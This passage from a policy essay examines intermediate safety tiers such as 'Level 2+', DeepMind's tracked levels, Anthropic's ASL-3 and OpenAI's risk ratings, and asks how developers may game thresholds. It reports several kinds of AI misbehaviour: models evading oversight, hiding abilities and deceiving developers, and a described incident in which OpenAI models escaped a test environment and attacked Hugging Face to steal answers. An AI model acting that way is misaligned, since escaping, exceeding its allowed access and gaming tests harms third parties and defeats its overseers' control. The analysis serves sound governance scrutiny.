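AI companies use intermediate labels too, but their incentives are more mixed, because a higher safety tier brings burdens as well as prestige. Under some of these labels, a company applies the next level's safeguards to a model before anyone has shown that the model needs them. Other labels may let a company stop short of a demanding threshold. To tell the two kinds apart, it helps to ask whether the label carries duties of its own and whether it brings forward or postpones the duties of the next level.

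### "Level 2+" and "Level 2++"

Under J3016, a car that only stays in its lane and keeps its distance on a motorway is Level 2. So is a car that can change lanes, stop at traffic lights and turn left across oncoming traffic, if its driver must watch the road throughout. Carmakers use "Level 2+", and sometimes "Level 2++", to advertise the more capable cars.

SAE International accepts neither term. In a 2021 interview with SAE's magazine Autonomous Vehicle Engineering, one of the people behind that year's edition of J3016 said that there was no such thing as Level 2-Plus, and added, "There are no in-betweens!" The definitions support this, because Levels 2 and 3 differ in whether the driver has to supervise, and the driver either does or doesn't. A car that makes a dangerous mistake on one trip in a thousand still needs an attentive driver on every trip, because nobody knows in advance which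 one will go wrong. "Almost Level 3" describes how rarely a car makes mistakes, which the J3016 levels don't measure.

In *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024), Koopman acknowledges that J3016 prohibits the label "Level 2+" but wants to change that. He argues that Level 2+ cars are already on the road and hurting people, so they need a consistent name whether or not SAE approves. He would apply the label to a Level 2 feature that can also move from one road to another at an intersection or interchange, for example by taking a motorway exit or turning at a junction. A feature that only changes lanes on the same road would stay at Level 2. Under his proposal, regulators would treat Level 2+ features like Level 3 systems. He counts Tesla's Full Self-Driving and Navigate on Autopilot as Level 2+.

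Koopman's worry about inattentive drivers, which also led him to criticise J3016, is greater for these cars. In a November 2022 essay, he considered a car waiting to turn left. A driver waits for a gap before accelerating, but a person supervising the car has to notice that it has begun to pull out in front of someone, and brake in time. He doubts that even a driver-monitoring system will ensure a quick reaction after the car has driven almost perfectly for hours. He therefore wants the car to keep itself safe for ten or thirty seconds, sometimes longer, until the driver is ready, which is closer to what Level 3 requires.

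As makers use it now, the label adds no duties. It doesn't delay any either, because a supervised car never had Level 3's duties. But it makes staying at Level 2 more attractive, since a company can sell something that sounds close to Level 3 and leave the driver responsible when it fails. In 2022, Koopman listed abuse of the Level 2 and 2+ designations to evade regulation among the strategies he expected from the industry, but he did not estimate how many makers would do it.

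The plus sign in "Level 2+" can still help buyers, because "Level 2" alone doesn't distinguish a lane-centring car from one that turns at junctions. But without a shared definition, one maker's Level 2+ may be another's ordinary Level 2.

Koopman's definition would solve that problem and attach duties to the label, but it would also create a new threshold that makers could stay just below. A maker could disable turns and exits to keep a motorway system at Level 2, although a driver's attention also drifts on a long, easy stretch of motorway. Koopman cites deaths involving plain Level 2 features, including crashes in which cars drove under lorries crossing their path. He chose the junction test because it is simple and fairly unambiguous, and he accepts that someone would have to define "roadway" carefully. In a separate scheme that would replace the levels, he draws the line for supervised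 driving at Level 2, which would also cover the motorway system.

### Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs). A TCL marks an ability that could lead to "significant" harm, while a Critical Capability Level (CCL) marks one that could lead to "severe" harm. In an update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Flynn, King and Dragan wrote that TCLs are meant to spot less extreme risks sooner.

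There are two TCLs so far. One covers models that help people with low to medium resources carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks whose harm would be significant but not severe. The other concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it if it can learn enough about its own deployment and evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

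When a model reaches the weapons TCL, Google DeepMind builds safeguards, tests them and assesses the remaining risk. An internal governance body must accept that risk before any general release. A CCL requires the same steps, plus a safety case (the documented case for release) and a recommended level of security. For the stealth TCL, the company periodically assesses models, including their risky internal uses, such as automating AI research. If it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

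TCLs therefore carry their own duties, which apply to models still below the CCL. The framework's older alert thresholds are weaker. They are set just below a CCL, and crossing one indicates that a model may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. This leads to a response plan, which may include moving the threshold if the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the CCL is still distant.

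Google DeepMind might be able to avoid a CCL's requirements because the line between "significant" and "severe" harm is unclear. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a commentary by a member of GovAI's team, welcomes TCLs as good practice because earlier versions tied mitigation mainly to CCLs, but notes that the company does not explain how the two kinds of harm differ in practice. Suppose testers find that a model would help a small group carry out an attack, but experts disagree widely about the likely number of casualties. Under the previous version, the company had to place the model either at the CCL or below every weapons threshold. Now it can choose the TCL. This adds protection if the company would otherwise have chosen no threshold, but spares it the safety case if it would otherwise have chosen the CCL. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which had happened.

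An earlier version of the framework dealt with deceptive reasoning through CCLs, on an exploratory basis, according to Flynn and colleagues. The 2026 stealth threshold also starts from a model's instrumental reasoning, meaning its ability to work out steps towards a goal, but it is only a TCL. This looks like a demotion, although the new threshold comes with a set process, so the lower label may bring firmer duties. The GovAI commentary calls the threshold's definition notably vague. One merit of the phrase "cannot rule out" is that missing evidence counts towards reaching the threshold instead of against it.

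### Security Level 2+

The same framework contains a "Security Level 2+", which grades how Google DeepMind protects its models against theft and tampering. It starts from Level 2 on a scale published by the research organisation RAND, and adds measures against insiders and against well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. Examples include background checks, teams that look for insider threats, and round-the-clock incident response. Google DeepMind recommends this level for its CCLs on weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

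This plus sign stands for extra measures, but the company writes only that they "may include" its examples, so no single example is compulsory. According to the GovAI commentary, earlier versions recommended plain Level 2 for these abilities, so the new label raised the standard.

Level 2+ is still below Level 3, which Google DeepMind recommends once a model has been used to accelerate AI progress substantially. The company concedes that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but judges that stronger security would probably not justify the harm to innovation, because automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage from a theft. The change from the earlier recommendation supports a charitable reading of Level 2+, though a critic could describe it as a way of declining Level 3. The company may also accept less security than it recommends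 if it considers the existing level adequate, for instance because other developers protect similar models no better. This exception weakens all of its security levels.

### Models treated as if they had reached a level

A company can also apply the next level's safeguards because it cannot show that a model is below the threshold. Anthropic's October 2024 policy required the company to make a case that each model was far enough below a threshold and, if it could not, to "act as though the model has surpassed" it. Uncertainty therefore costs the developer money that it would save if safeguards were required only after proof that a model had crossed the threshold.

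In May 2025, Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* announced that Claude Opus 4 would launch with ASL-3 safeguards, although the company had not determined that the model needed them. The threshold for requiring them was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

One trial shows how close the decision was. According to Anthropic's system card for Opus 4, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored an average of 25 percent. Those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, averaged 63 percent, which Anthropic calculated as 2.53 times as much. Every participant made critical errors. The company had decided beforehand that an increase of up to 2.8 times would keep the risk acceptable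 and that one of 5 times would add significant risk.

The result was below the lower limit, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. Other evidence suggested the higher level, including a best score of 83 percent on one long virology task, above the 80 percent mark that Anthropic treated as a sign that a model had crossed the threshold. A company that wanted to stay at ASL-2 could still have used the trial to argue for it, but Anthropic did not.

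The precautionary label required all the ASL-3 protections, including filters on weapons-related requests and more than 100 security controls. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had started this work even though its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require it. This gave Anthropic time to test the protections before it needed them. The company acknowledged that the filters would occasionally affect users' legitimate requests.

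A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether Anthropic had technically avoided breaking an earlier commitment by treating Opus 4 as ASL-3 without declaring that it had reached that level. A company could evade a commitment this way, though the question is not evidence that Anthropic did. Much depends on each commitment's wording. In the policy then in force, Anthropic promised to specify the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that "reaches" it. Treating a model as if it had reached the threshold does not clearly trigger that promise. According to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company had also promised to re-evaluate its thresholds whenever it upgraded to a new set of safeguards, which applies whether or not anyone has confirmed the model's level.

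OpenAI made a looser statement about cybersecurity in late 2025. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* quoted the company as "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'high' levels". GPT-5 had scored 27 percent on a hacking exercise in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November. With scores rising this fast, a company that waited to confirm a High rating before building safeguards could easily be too late.

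However, planning as though a model could be High is a weaker step than releasing it as though it were High. The statement committed OpenAI to planning and evaluation, but the safeguards for High apply only once the company gives a particular model that rating. One precedent is encouraging. As Axios recounts, OpenAI issued a similar warning about biological weapons in June 2025, and it gave a High rating to ChatGPT Agent, which it released the following month.

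Anthropic had moved Claude Opus 4 up a level because of doubt about weapons, but in February 2026 it left Claude Opus 4.6's classification unchanged despite doubt about the model's research ability. The threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it would like, but it still determined that the model was below the threshold. It also published a report on the risk that the model would commit sabotage. Crossing the threshold would have required a case explaining how the company had reduced the risks from a model with misaligned goals, so the report met something close to that requirement early.

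### The autonomy checkpoint

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, triggered ASL-3 when a model reached a threshold for autonomous replication, based on abilities that might let it sustain and copy itself without human help. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this threshold with a "checkpoint", the ability to carry out a wide range of software engineering tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint would lead to more tests and faster preparation for stronger safeguards, but would not automatically require them. ASL-3 security was required only at a higher threshold, where a model could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work or dramatically accelerate AI development.

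Anthropic explained that it had originally wanted to set some threshold while it learned more about the threats. It now believed that the abilities it had first considered did not require ASL-3. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* called the change an unexplained downgrade that committed the company to no particular action.

The commenter overstated both points. Anthropic did give a reason, though with little evidence, and committed to some actions. By May 2025, its policy listed three consequences of reaching the checkpoint. The company would aim to have met or nearly met the ASL-3 security standard, would publish an update on its progress, and would begin testing for the full research thresholds. The security standard is the only safeguard among these, and the company promised only to aim for it.

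The same commenter withdrew some other claims after another reader corrected them, but maintained that the policy now tied test results to responses less firmly. That criticism seems right. The old trigger for autonomy was passing at least half of a set of tasks. Under the new policy, staff make an overall case, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge.

Anthropic applied the checkpoint to the Claude 4 models using two tests, and the result was unclear. Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 out of 42 hard programming problems, short of the required half. On a task of removing near-duplicate lines from a file, it succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts, or 33 percent, above the 20 percent threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside it, had similarly mixed results, solving 15.4 problems and succeeding in 8 of 29 attempts at the second task. Anthropic concluded that the second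 test had become too easy to rule anything out.

Sonnet 4 required only ASL-2 safeguards. Opus 4 received ASL-3 safeguards because of concerns about biological weapons, not its programming ability. The security that the checkpoint was meant to encourage was therefore in place for another reason, so we cannot tell from this episode whether the checkpoint would have led to it.

The checkpoint is an early trigger relative to the research threshold above it, because it brings testing forward. Compared with the 2023 policy, however, it postpones ASL-3, because Anthropic had promised safeguards for an ability that now led mainly to more tests. Anthropic may have been right that the original threshold was too cautious, but that judgement also saved the company work.

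### When the label helps and when it is an escape

| Label | Duties of its own | Effect on the next level's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Level 2+, as makers use it | None | Makes it easier to put them off |
| Level 2+, as Koopman defines it | Those of Level 3 | Brings them forward |
| Tracked Capability Level | Safeguards and risk assessment | Brings most forward, but may postpone the safety case in a borderline case |
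| Security Level 2+ | Extra security, with flexible measures | Brings part of Level 3 security forward |
| OpenAI's planning for High | Planning and evaluation | Prepares for them |
| Precautionary ASL-3 | All ASL-3 safeguards | Brings them forward |
| Autonomy checkpoint | Tests, an update and a security goal | Postpones them compared with 2023 |

Intermediate labels are most useful where a threshold is a notch, meaning that crossing it sharply increases a developer's obligations, because the developer then has a strong incentive to find that a model falls just short. An intermediate label weakens that incentive. It also gives the developer time to build safeguards, since no company could design and install 100 security controls in the week after a worrying test.

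The opposite argument is that each added level lets a company stop there and still look responsible. A developer that has announced a new level and taken some measures can more easily resist calls for the remaining ones. This danger is greatest where the boundary above the new level is vague, as it is between significant and severe harm, and where the developer alone decides which side of it a model is on.

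Comparing a framework with its previous version often reveals more than the label does. Google DeepMind added its weapons TCL below a CCL that remained in place, so the new label can delay duties only if the company uses it for models that belong in the higher class. Anthropic replaced a threshold with its checkpoint, which delayed a duty for every model that would have met the old condition.

It also matters whether safeguards apply by default while a model's level is undecided. When Anthropic announced Opus 4, it set no date for deciding whether the model had really crossed the weapons threshold, and said it might remove the protections if the model had not. The lack of a deadline does little harm, because the safeguards stay on in the meantime. But when it is unclear whether a model has passed from a TCL to a CCL, the developer can go without a safety case for as long as the doubt lasts.

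## How developers choose their own level

A developer that classifies its own system has a stake in the result. It can save money by finding that its system falls short of a level that requires expensive safeguards, or gain by claiming a higher level that impresses customers. These incentives don't prove that any developer has assigned a false level. Proving that would require either a pattern across many products that only the threshold can explain, or records showing that a developer assigned one level while knowing that its system met the definition of another.

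### What a notch is worth

A notch is a jump in cost or duty at a threshold. Suppose a model is worth 1 million dollars to its developer for every point it scores on a capability scale, and a score of 70 or more requires safeguards that cost 8 million. A model that scores just under 70 is worth almost 70 million dollars. A model that scores 73 is worth 65 million after the safeguards, about 5 million less. The developer only makes up the loss at 78 points, where the model is worth 70 million after the safeguards. Any model that would score between 70 and 78 is therefore worth more to its developer if it scores just under 70.

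The developer can put the model there honestly, by ending training early or removing an ability, or dishonestly, by reporting 69.9 for a model that scores 73. The table shows the model's value in each case, in millions of dollars before any penalty. The last column assumes customers pay for what the model can really do.

| True score | Developer declares it | Developer holds the model just below 70 | Developer reports just below 70 but keeps the ability |
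|---|---|---|---|
| 73 | 65 | About 70 | 73 |
| 78 | 70 | About 70 | 78 |
| 90 | 82 | About 70 | 90 |

Holding a model back stops being profitable at 78 points, but a false report saves the full 8 million at any score. If customers instead trust the published score, a false report earns no more than holding the model back, so it also stops being profitable at 78 points.

Misreporting pays when the saving exceeds the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. With a saving of 8 million dollars and a penalty of 20 million, a false report pays if the chance of detection is below 40 percent. Legal penalties can be much smaller. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, with a maximum penalty of 1 million dollars per violation (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).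 In the example, one such fine would be smaller than the saving even if detection were certain. A developer that is caught may also face further fines, lawsuits and lost customers, and may still have to pay for the safeguards.

The deterrent weakens further when the score is uncertain or the threshold is vague. For example, if tests put a model somewhere between 66 and 74, an investigator would struggle to show that a developer reporting "below 70" had lied.

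Prestige has the opposite effect. If passing 70 brings 3 million dollars in publicity, the net cost of passing falls to 5 million, and the developer is tempted only when its score is between 70 and 75. If the publicity is worth more than 8 million, the developer gains by claiming a score it has not reached. The model also leaves out employees who would object to a false report and the developer's own wish not to cause a disaster.

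### Heavier cars in Japan

Economists can measure responses to a notch when a rule has fixed steps and applies to many products. Japan's fuel-economy standards, first set in 1979, meet both conditions. They allow heavier cars to use more fuel, and the requirement falls in steps as weight rises. Under the older of two recent standards, the target dropped from 13 kilometres per litre to 10.5 when a car's weight reached 1,520 kilograms. Each carmaker had to meet the sales-weighted average of its cars' targets, so adding a few kilograms to one model could ease the requirement on the whole company.

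Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, looked for signs of this in government data on all new vehicles sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013. The data list between 1,100 and 1,700 versions a year. They sorted the versions into groups 10 kilograms wide and fitted a smooth curve through the counts, leaving out the groups at the steps. The curve estimates how many versions would have had each weight if the steps had not existed. Because any surplus at a step must have come from other weights, they adjusted the curve until its total matched the actual number of versions. They assumed that every added version came from the weight class just below, which probably understates how far some cars moved.

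There were 3.75 times as many versions at 1,520 kilograms as the curve predicted, and 8.5 times as many at 2,020 kilograms. Ito and Sallee estimate that, in response to the policy, carmakers made about 10 percent of vehicles an average of 110 kilograms heavier.

The best evidence that the regulation caused this came in 2009, when the government introduced a new standard with narrower steps at different weights. The clusters moved to the new steps, which a preference for round numbers or an engineering habit would not explain. The government also began to subsidise individual models that met the new targets, so the later clusters may reflect either the standard or the subsidy. The earlier clusters, however, had formed under the standard alone.

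The added weight worked against the purpose of the rule, since heavier cars burn more fuel, and it made the cars more dangerous to people outside them. Ito and Sallee give a back-of-the-envelope estimate, as they call it, that the additional deaths cost about 1 billion dollars a year. They assume that altered versions made up 10 percent of the roughly 5 million cars sold annually, although their data cover the number of versions, not sales.

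The cars really did weigh what the makers reported, so the study is strong evidence that companies redesign products to reach the favourable side of a notch, but not that they report falsely. Responses also vary from one rule to another. Ito and Sallee cite an earlier study which found that livestock businesses shrank to stay under a size threshold. Another study they cite, on the US Clean Air Act's exemption for small firms in polluted counties, found that firms moved to unregulated counties but did not find that they manipulated their size.

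AI developers would find such precision harder. They can't train a model to score exactly 69.9 on a test of dangerous ability, whereas a carmaker can adjust a car's weight to within 10 kilograms. There are also far too few leading models to study clustering statistically. A threshold based on training compute would be closer to the Japanese case, because developers can measure and control compute exactly.

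### Thresholds in training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26 and applies its strictest requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Legislators favor compute because a developer can calculate it in advance, whereas a dangerous ability may appear only in tests of the finished model.

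A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations needed to train a model by multiplying its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) by the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in its training data, and then by six. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the European threshold of 10^25. Training it on 17 trillion tokens takes 1.02 × 10^25, which exceeds the threshold. The second model would hardly be more dangerous than the first, but its developer would have to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model for systemic risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft.

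Compute was always an indirect measure of ability, and three techniques have made it a weaker one:

- In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Suppose a "student" has 20 billion parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens, a tenth of them written by a "teacher" with 1 trillion parameters. Training the student takes about 1.2 × 10^24 operations. Writing the teacher's share adds 2 × 10^24, since producing a token takes about two operations per parameter. The total is less than a third of the European threshold, even if the teacher's own training far exceeded it.
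- Later training can add abilities cheaply. A developer may take a finished model and train it further on programming or scientific reasoning, using a small fraction of the original compute. Someone else can do the same with a model whose parameters are public.
- Test-time computation is the work a model does while answering. A model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers can solve problems that defeat the same model when it writes 1,000. Its training compute is the same in both cases.

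The AI Act and SB 53 make it harder for developers to split one large training run into several small ones and declare only the first. A recital of the AI Act counts computation for work intended to improve a model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, so the sum above includes the computation the teacher used to generate data. SB 53 also counts later fine-tuning and other substantial changes by the developer. Neither law counts test-time computation, and on a natural reading, neither counts the teacher's own training toward the student's total.

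A model that meets the European threshold is presumed to pose systemic risk, but its developer can contest this. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it. The notice may argue that, exceptionally, the model does not pose systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. If the Commission rejects the arguments as insufficient, the developer's duties stand. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, taking into account the model's data, test results and number of users. After six months, the developer of a designated model may ask for a reassessment.

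This second power matters most for gaming, because a developer that trains a distilled model to 9 × 10^24 operations avoids the presumption but cannot be sure of avoiding the duties. However, the Commission has to notice the model first, and a developer below the threshold has no duty to notify the Commission. The operation count alone would not show whether the developer meant to stay under the threshold, because developers use distillation and test-time computation mainly to make models cheaper or better.

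OpenAI has two level frameworks. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for legal compliance, depends on the legal compute thresholds, but OpenAI states that the Preparedness Framework does not. A capable model trained with little compute could therefore fall outside the *Frontier Governance Framework* and still reach High or Critical in the Preparedness Framework.

### Tesla's Level 2 and "Full Self-Driving"

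Tesla described the same line of products very differently to a regulator and to its customers. In letters to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) in late 2020, it classified City Streets as Level 2. The feature steered, stopped and turned on ordinary urban roads, and a small group of customers had begun to try it. Tesla said the driver had to supervise City Streets because it could not recognise or respond to some situations, including road debris, emergency vehicles and construction zones. Tesla expected the final release to be Level 2 too. The letters became public in March 2021, after the legal website PlainSite obtained them through a records request.

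California's rules for testing autonomous vehicles applied only at Level 3 and above. Companies needed a permit and trained test drivers, and had to report collisions to the DMV within ten days and report each year how often people took over from the system. Because City Streets was Level 2, Tesla could let ordinary customers try an unfinished version on public roads without meeting those requirements.

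Tesla sold City Streets as part of a package called "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla's website described a system designed to make short and long trips with no action by the person in the driver's seat. J3016 assigns levels by design intent. That description sounds like Level 4, even if a driver still has to supervise the test version. Koopman and the law professor William Widen used this kind of reasoning in 2022 to argue that Tesla was wrong to call its test software Level 2.

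Tesla had good grounds for classifying the system as Level 2, and its advertising seems to have been less accurate than that classification. Its letters described the feature that customers were using, while the website described one that Tesla hoped to build. The car required its driver to pay attention, and a system that misses road debris cannot take over the detection and response that Level 3 demands. Tesla's engineers appear to have agreed. According to the DMV's notes of a March 2021 call, the company's director of Autopilot software confirmed that the system was Level 2 and said that a public prediction by Elon Musk, the chief executive, did not match engineering reality.

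The DMV told a state senator in January 2022 that it was reconsidering whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving feature fell outside its testing rules. But the case it filed that July was about marketing. The DMV accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" and with the description on its website. Tesla replied that it had told customers to supervise the car, that the DMV had known about the names for years without objecting, and that the constitution protected its speech. In 2024, while the case was pending, Tesla renamed the feature "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

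An administrative judge found against Tesla after a hearing in 2025. The DMV adopted the decision that December, but held back a proposed 30-day suspension of the company's licences to give it time to comply. In February 2026, the DMV announced that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would not face a suspension. Tesla sued the same month to overturn the finding that it had advertised falsely.

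Subject to that challenge, the decision establishes that Tesla's names misled consumers, but not that Tesla assigned the wrong level. If anything, the DMV's argument depended on the cars being Level 2, since "Full Self-Driving" would have been less misleading on a car that drove itself. Tesla benefited from a lower level with the regulator and a more impressive name with buyers, and a framework that governs only the level number cannot prevent a company from doing this.

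Federal rules also distinguish between these levels, but they still apply to Level 2. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes in which a system at Levels 2 to 5 was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Under the version that took effect in June 2025, companies had to report a Level 2 crash if it killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, or set off an airbag. For Levels 3 to 5, they also had to report less serious crashes that caused property damage.

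Tesla has filed reports in both categories. Its customers' cars count as Level 2, while the taxi service it opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 falls under the rules for higher levels. If a customer's car and a Tesla taxi each scraped a parked van at low speed, Tesla would have to report only the taxi's crash to the federal government. Comparing the number of reports in the two categories therefore makes Level 2 look safer than it is.

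### The argument that costly tiers go undeclared

When an AI company's tier depends on what its model can do, burdensome requirements at a higher tier put pressure on how the company interprets test results. Anthropic gave this as one reason for rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's commentary, the burden of the safeguards or the promised pause gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold. This could give the public a misleading picture of the risk.

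Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of Anthropic's new policy, describes strong pressure under the old one to conclude that models lacked the abilities that would trigger stricter safeguards, and that safeguards were on schedule. The next safeguards would have included protection against theft by state-backed attackers. He saw no way to achieve that soon without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting it almost as severely. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years, and declaring a threshold crossed could then have badly damaged the company. Karnofsky does not think this pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable determinations.

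He also doubts that the public would have gained much from a pause. A company may go through a long period in which its tests can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot persuade outsiders that it is high. He expects that if one company stopped during that period, its competitors would continue and many people would regard the warning as a false alarm. In terms of the notch, the declaration would do the developer great harm without making anyone much safer. His solution was to separate the description of risk from the penalty, so that a company could report a dangerous ability without automatically having to stop.

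GovAI's commentators largely accept this reasoning. They add that keeping the promise to pause and then using the policy's escape clause would have created another bad incentive. The clause let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor reached the same threshold without equivalent ones, so the company would have had a reason to argue that its model added little to the existing risk, even when it added a lot. But they also point out that the new reports still depend largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose.

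The argument is weaker as evidence because the company making it was also releasing itself from its most expensive commitment, and a developer could use the same reasoning against any safeguard that costs money. But Anthropic had little to gain from admitting that its own risk assessments had been under pressure, which makes the admission more credible. The admission is good evidence that the incentive existed and that people inside the company felt it, but it doesn't show whether the incentive changed any decision. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the research threshold, even though it was getting harder to rule out that the model had reached it. We would expect that finding under such pressure, but also if the model really was below the threshold.

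Companies have sometimes chosen a tier with stricter requirements. Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model needed them, and OpenAI declared in September 2026 that Astra was Critical. These cases rule out the strong claim that a company will never declare a threshold crossed when doing so brings burdensome requirements. They fit quite well with a weaker claim, that a company has much less reason to avoid a tier if it can meet the requirements soon than if it would have to stop for years. Anthropic had already prepared its safeguards when it made the decision, and OpenAI released Astra two days after announcing the tier.

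### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, OpenAI gave its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex a High rating in cybersecurity, then disagreed with critics about what the rating required. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on February 5, describes the model as the first that OpenAI treated as High in this area. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but it could not rule this out because the model had passed the marks OpenAI had set on all three of its cybersecurity tests.

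The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without all the safeguards required for a High rating. Five days after the system card appeared, Nolan (2026) reported the allegation and the company's reply in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The safeguards the group said were missing were against misalignment, and should stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging their research or hiding what it can do. Since SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, the group argued that OpenAI had broken the law as well as its own policy.

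The disagreement comes from two neighbouring columns in the Preparedness Framework. One lists the safeguards for High ability in cybersecurity, including protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The other describes the risk that a model able to get around technical restrictions could undermine OpenAI's control "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The Midas Project read the safeguards as written, while OpenAI read them as also subject to the autonomy condition in the risk column.

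OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that its wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that the safeguards applied regardless of the model's autonomy. It said it had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and promised to make this explicit in a future version. A spokesperson told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in indirect tests or in internal experts' judgement, and that the company was confident it had complied with the law. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, responded that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model.

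The critics' reading of the safeguards column is more natural. OpenAI's reading has some support, because the condition was already in the 2025 text before the complaint, and another part of the framework lists a misalignment report as a possible response to long-range autonomy. But OpenAI resolved the ambiguity in its own favour when the stricter reading would have required it to do more.

OpenAI also treated uncertainty differently in the two parts of the decision. For cybersecurity, it could not rule out High ability, so it applied the safeguards against misuse. For autonomy, it admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. It reasoned that it did not yet have evidence of the ability, and did not apply the safeguards. Under the cybersecurity standard, it would have had to show that the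 model lacked long-range autonomy.

Some evidence pointed toward long-range autonomy. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led international rankings for completing tasks autonomously. The system card reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, saw GPT-5.3-Codex make new findings after tens of hours of analysis and at least 50 million tokens. This evidence makes a confident finding of "no long-range autonomy" harder to justify from substitute tests alone, though it does not prove that the model could carry out a whole cyberattack without direction, which is closer to OpenAI's definition.

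OpenAI had been monitoring its internal use of such models for five months and took the results as a sign that GPT-5.3-Codex was unlikely to misbehave. However, it reviewed the model's work only afterwards, and it conceded that this monitoring could not prevent harm in the way an adequate safeguards report would require. If the critics' reading is correct, that concession comes close to showing that the company did not meet its own policy.

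Both sides accepted the High rating, so even then the episode would not be a misclassification in the usual sense. They disagreed about whether the model had long-range autonomy, which was a second classification within that rating, and about whether that made any difference. When Nolan reported the allegation, no court or regulator had ruled on it, and the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

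### Missing tiers and a lawsuit

The autonomy argument became harder to sustain in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test, two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased system, broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, quoted Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, as saying that the models clearly had long-range autonomy. The incident means that OpenAI could no longer use the same defence for its newer models, though it does not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy five months earlier.

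Johnston and Calvin also thought the attack met the definition of Critical, the tier that can halt development. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 as High and did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models in the attack were Critical. Johnston acknowledged that OpenAI might be able to avoid the Critical rating, because one of the tier's two definitions requires exploits "of all severity levels" and it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face were severe enough. The other definition covers a "novel" form of attack against a "hardened" target, carried out from only a general goal, and a determined developer could dispute both of the quoted words.

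Another complaint followed in September. According to Forlini, the Midas Project found that OpenAI had assigned no risk tiers to its major models since publishing its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May. The framework sets three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none yet for its fourth category, harmful manipulation. OpenAI replied that it was confident it was complying and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

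For cyberattacks, the omission makes little difference. The descriptions of Tiers 2 and 3 in OpenAI's document closely follow those of High and Critical in its Preparedness Framework, so a reader can infer that Astra belongs in Tier 3. Readers can't do the same for loss of control, because the framework covers only part of the subject, under AI self-improvement, and has no tier for a model that can reliably evade monitoring. The public therefore had no rating for the danger that the July attack had made most urgent.

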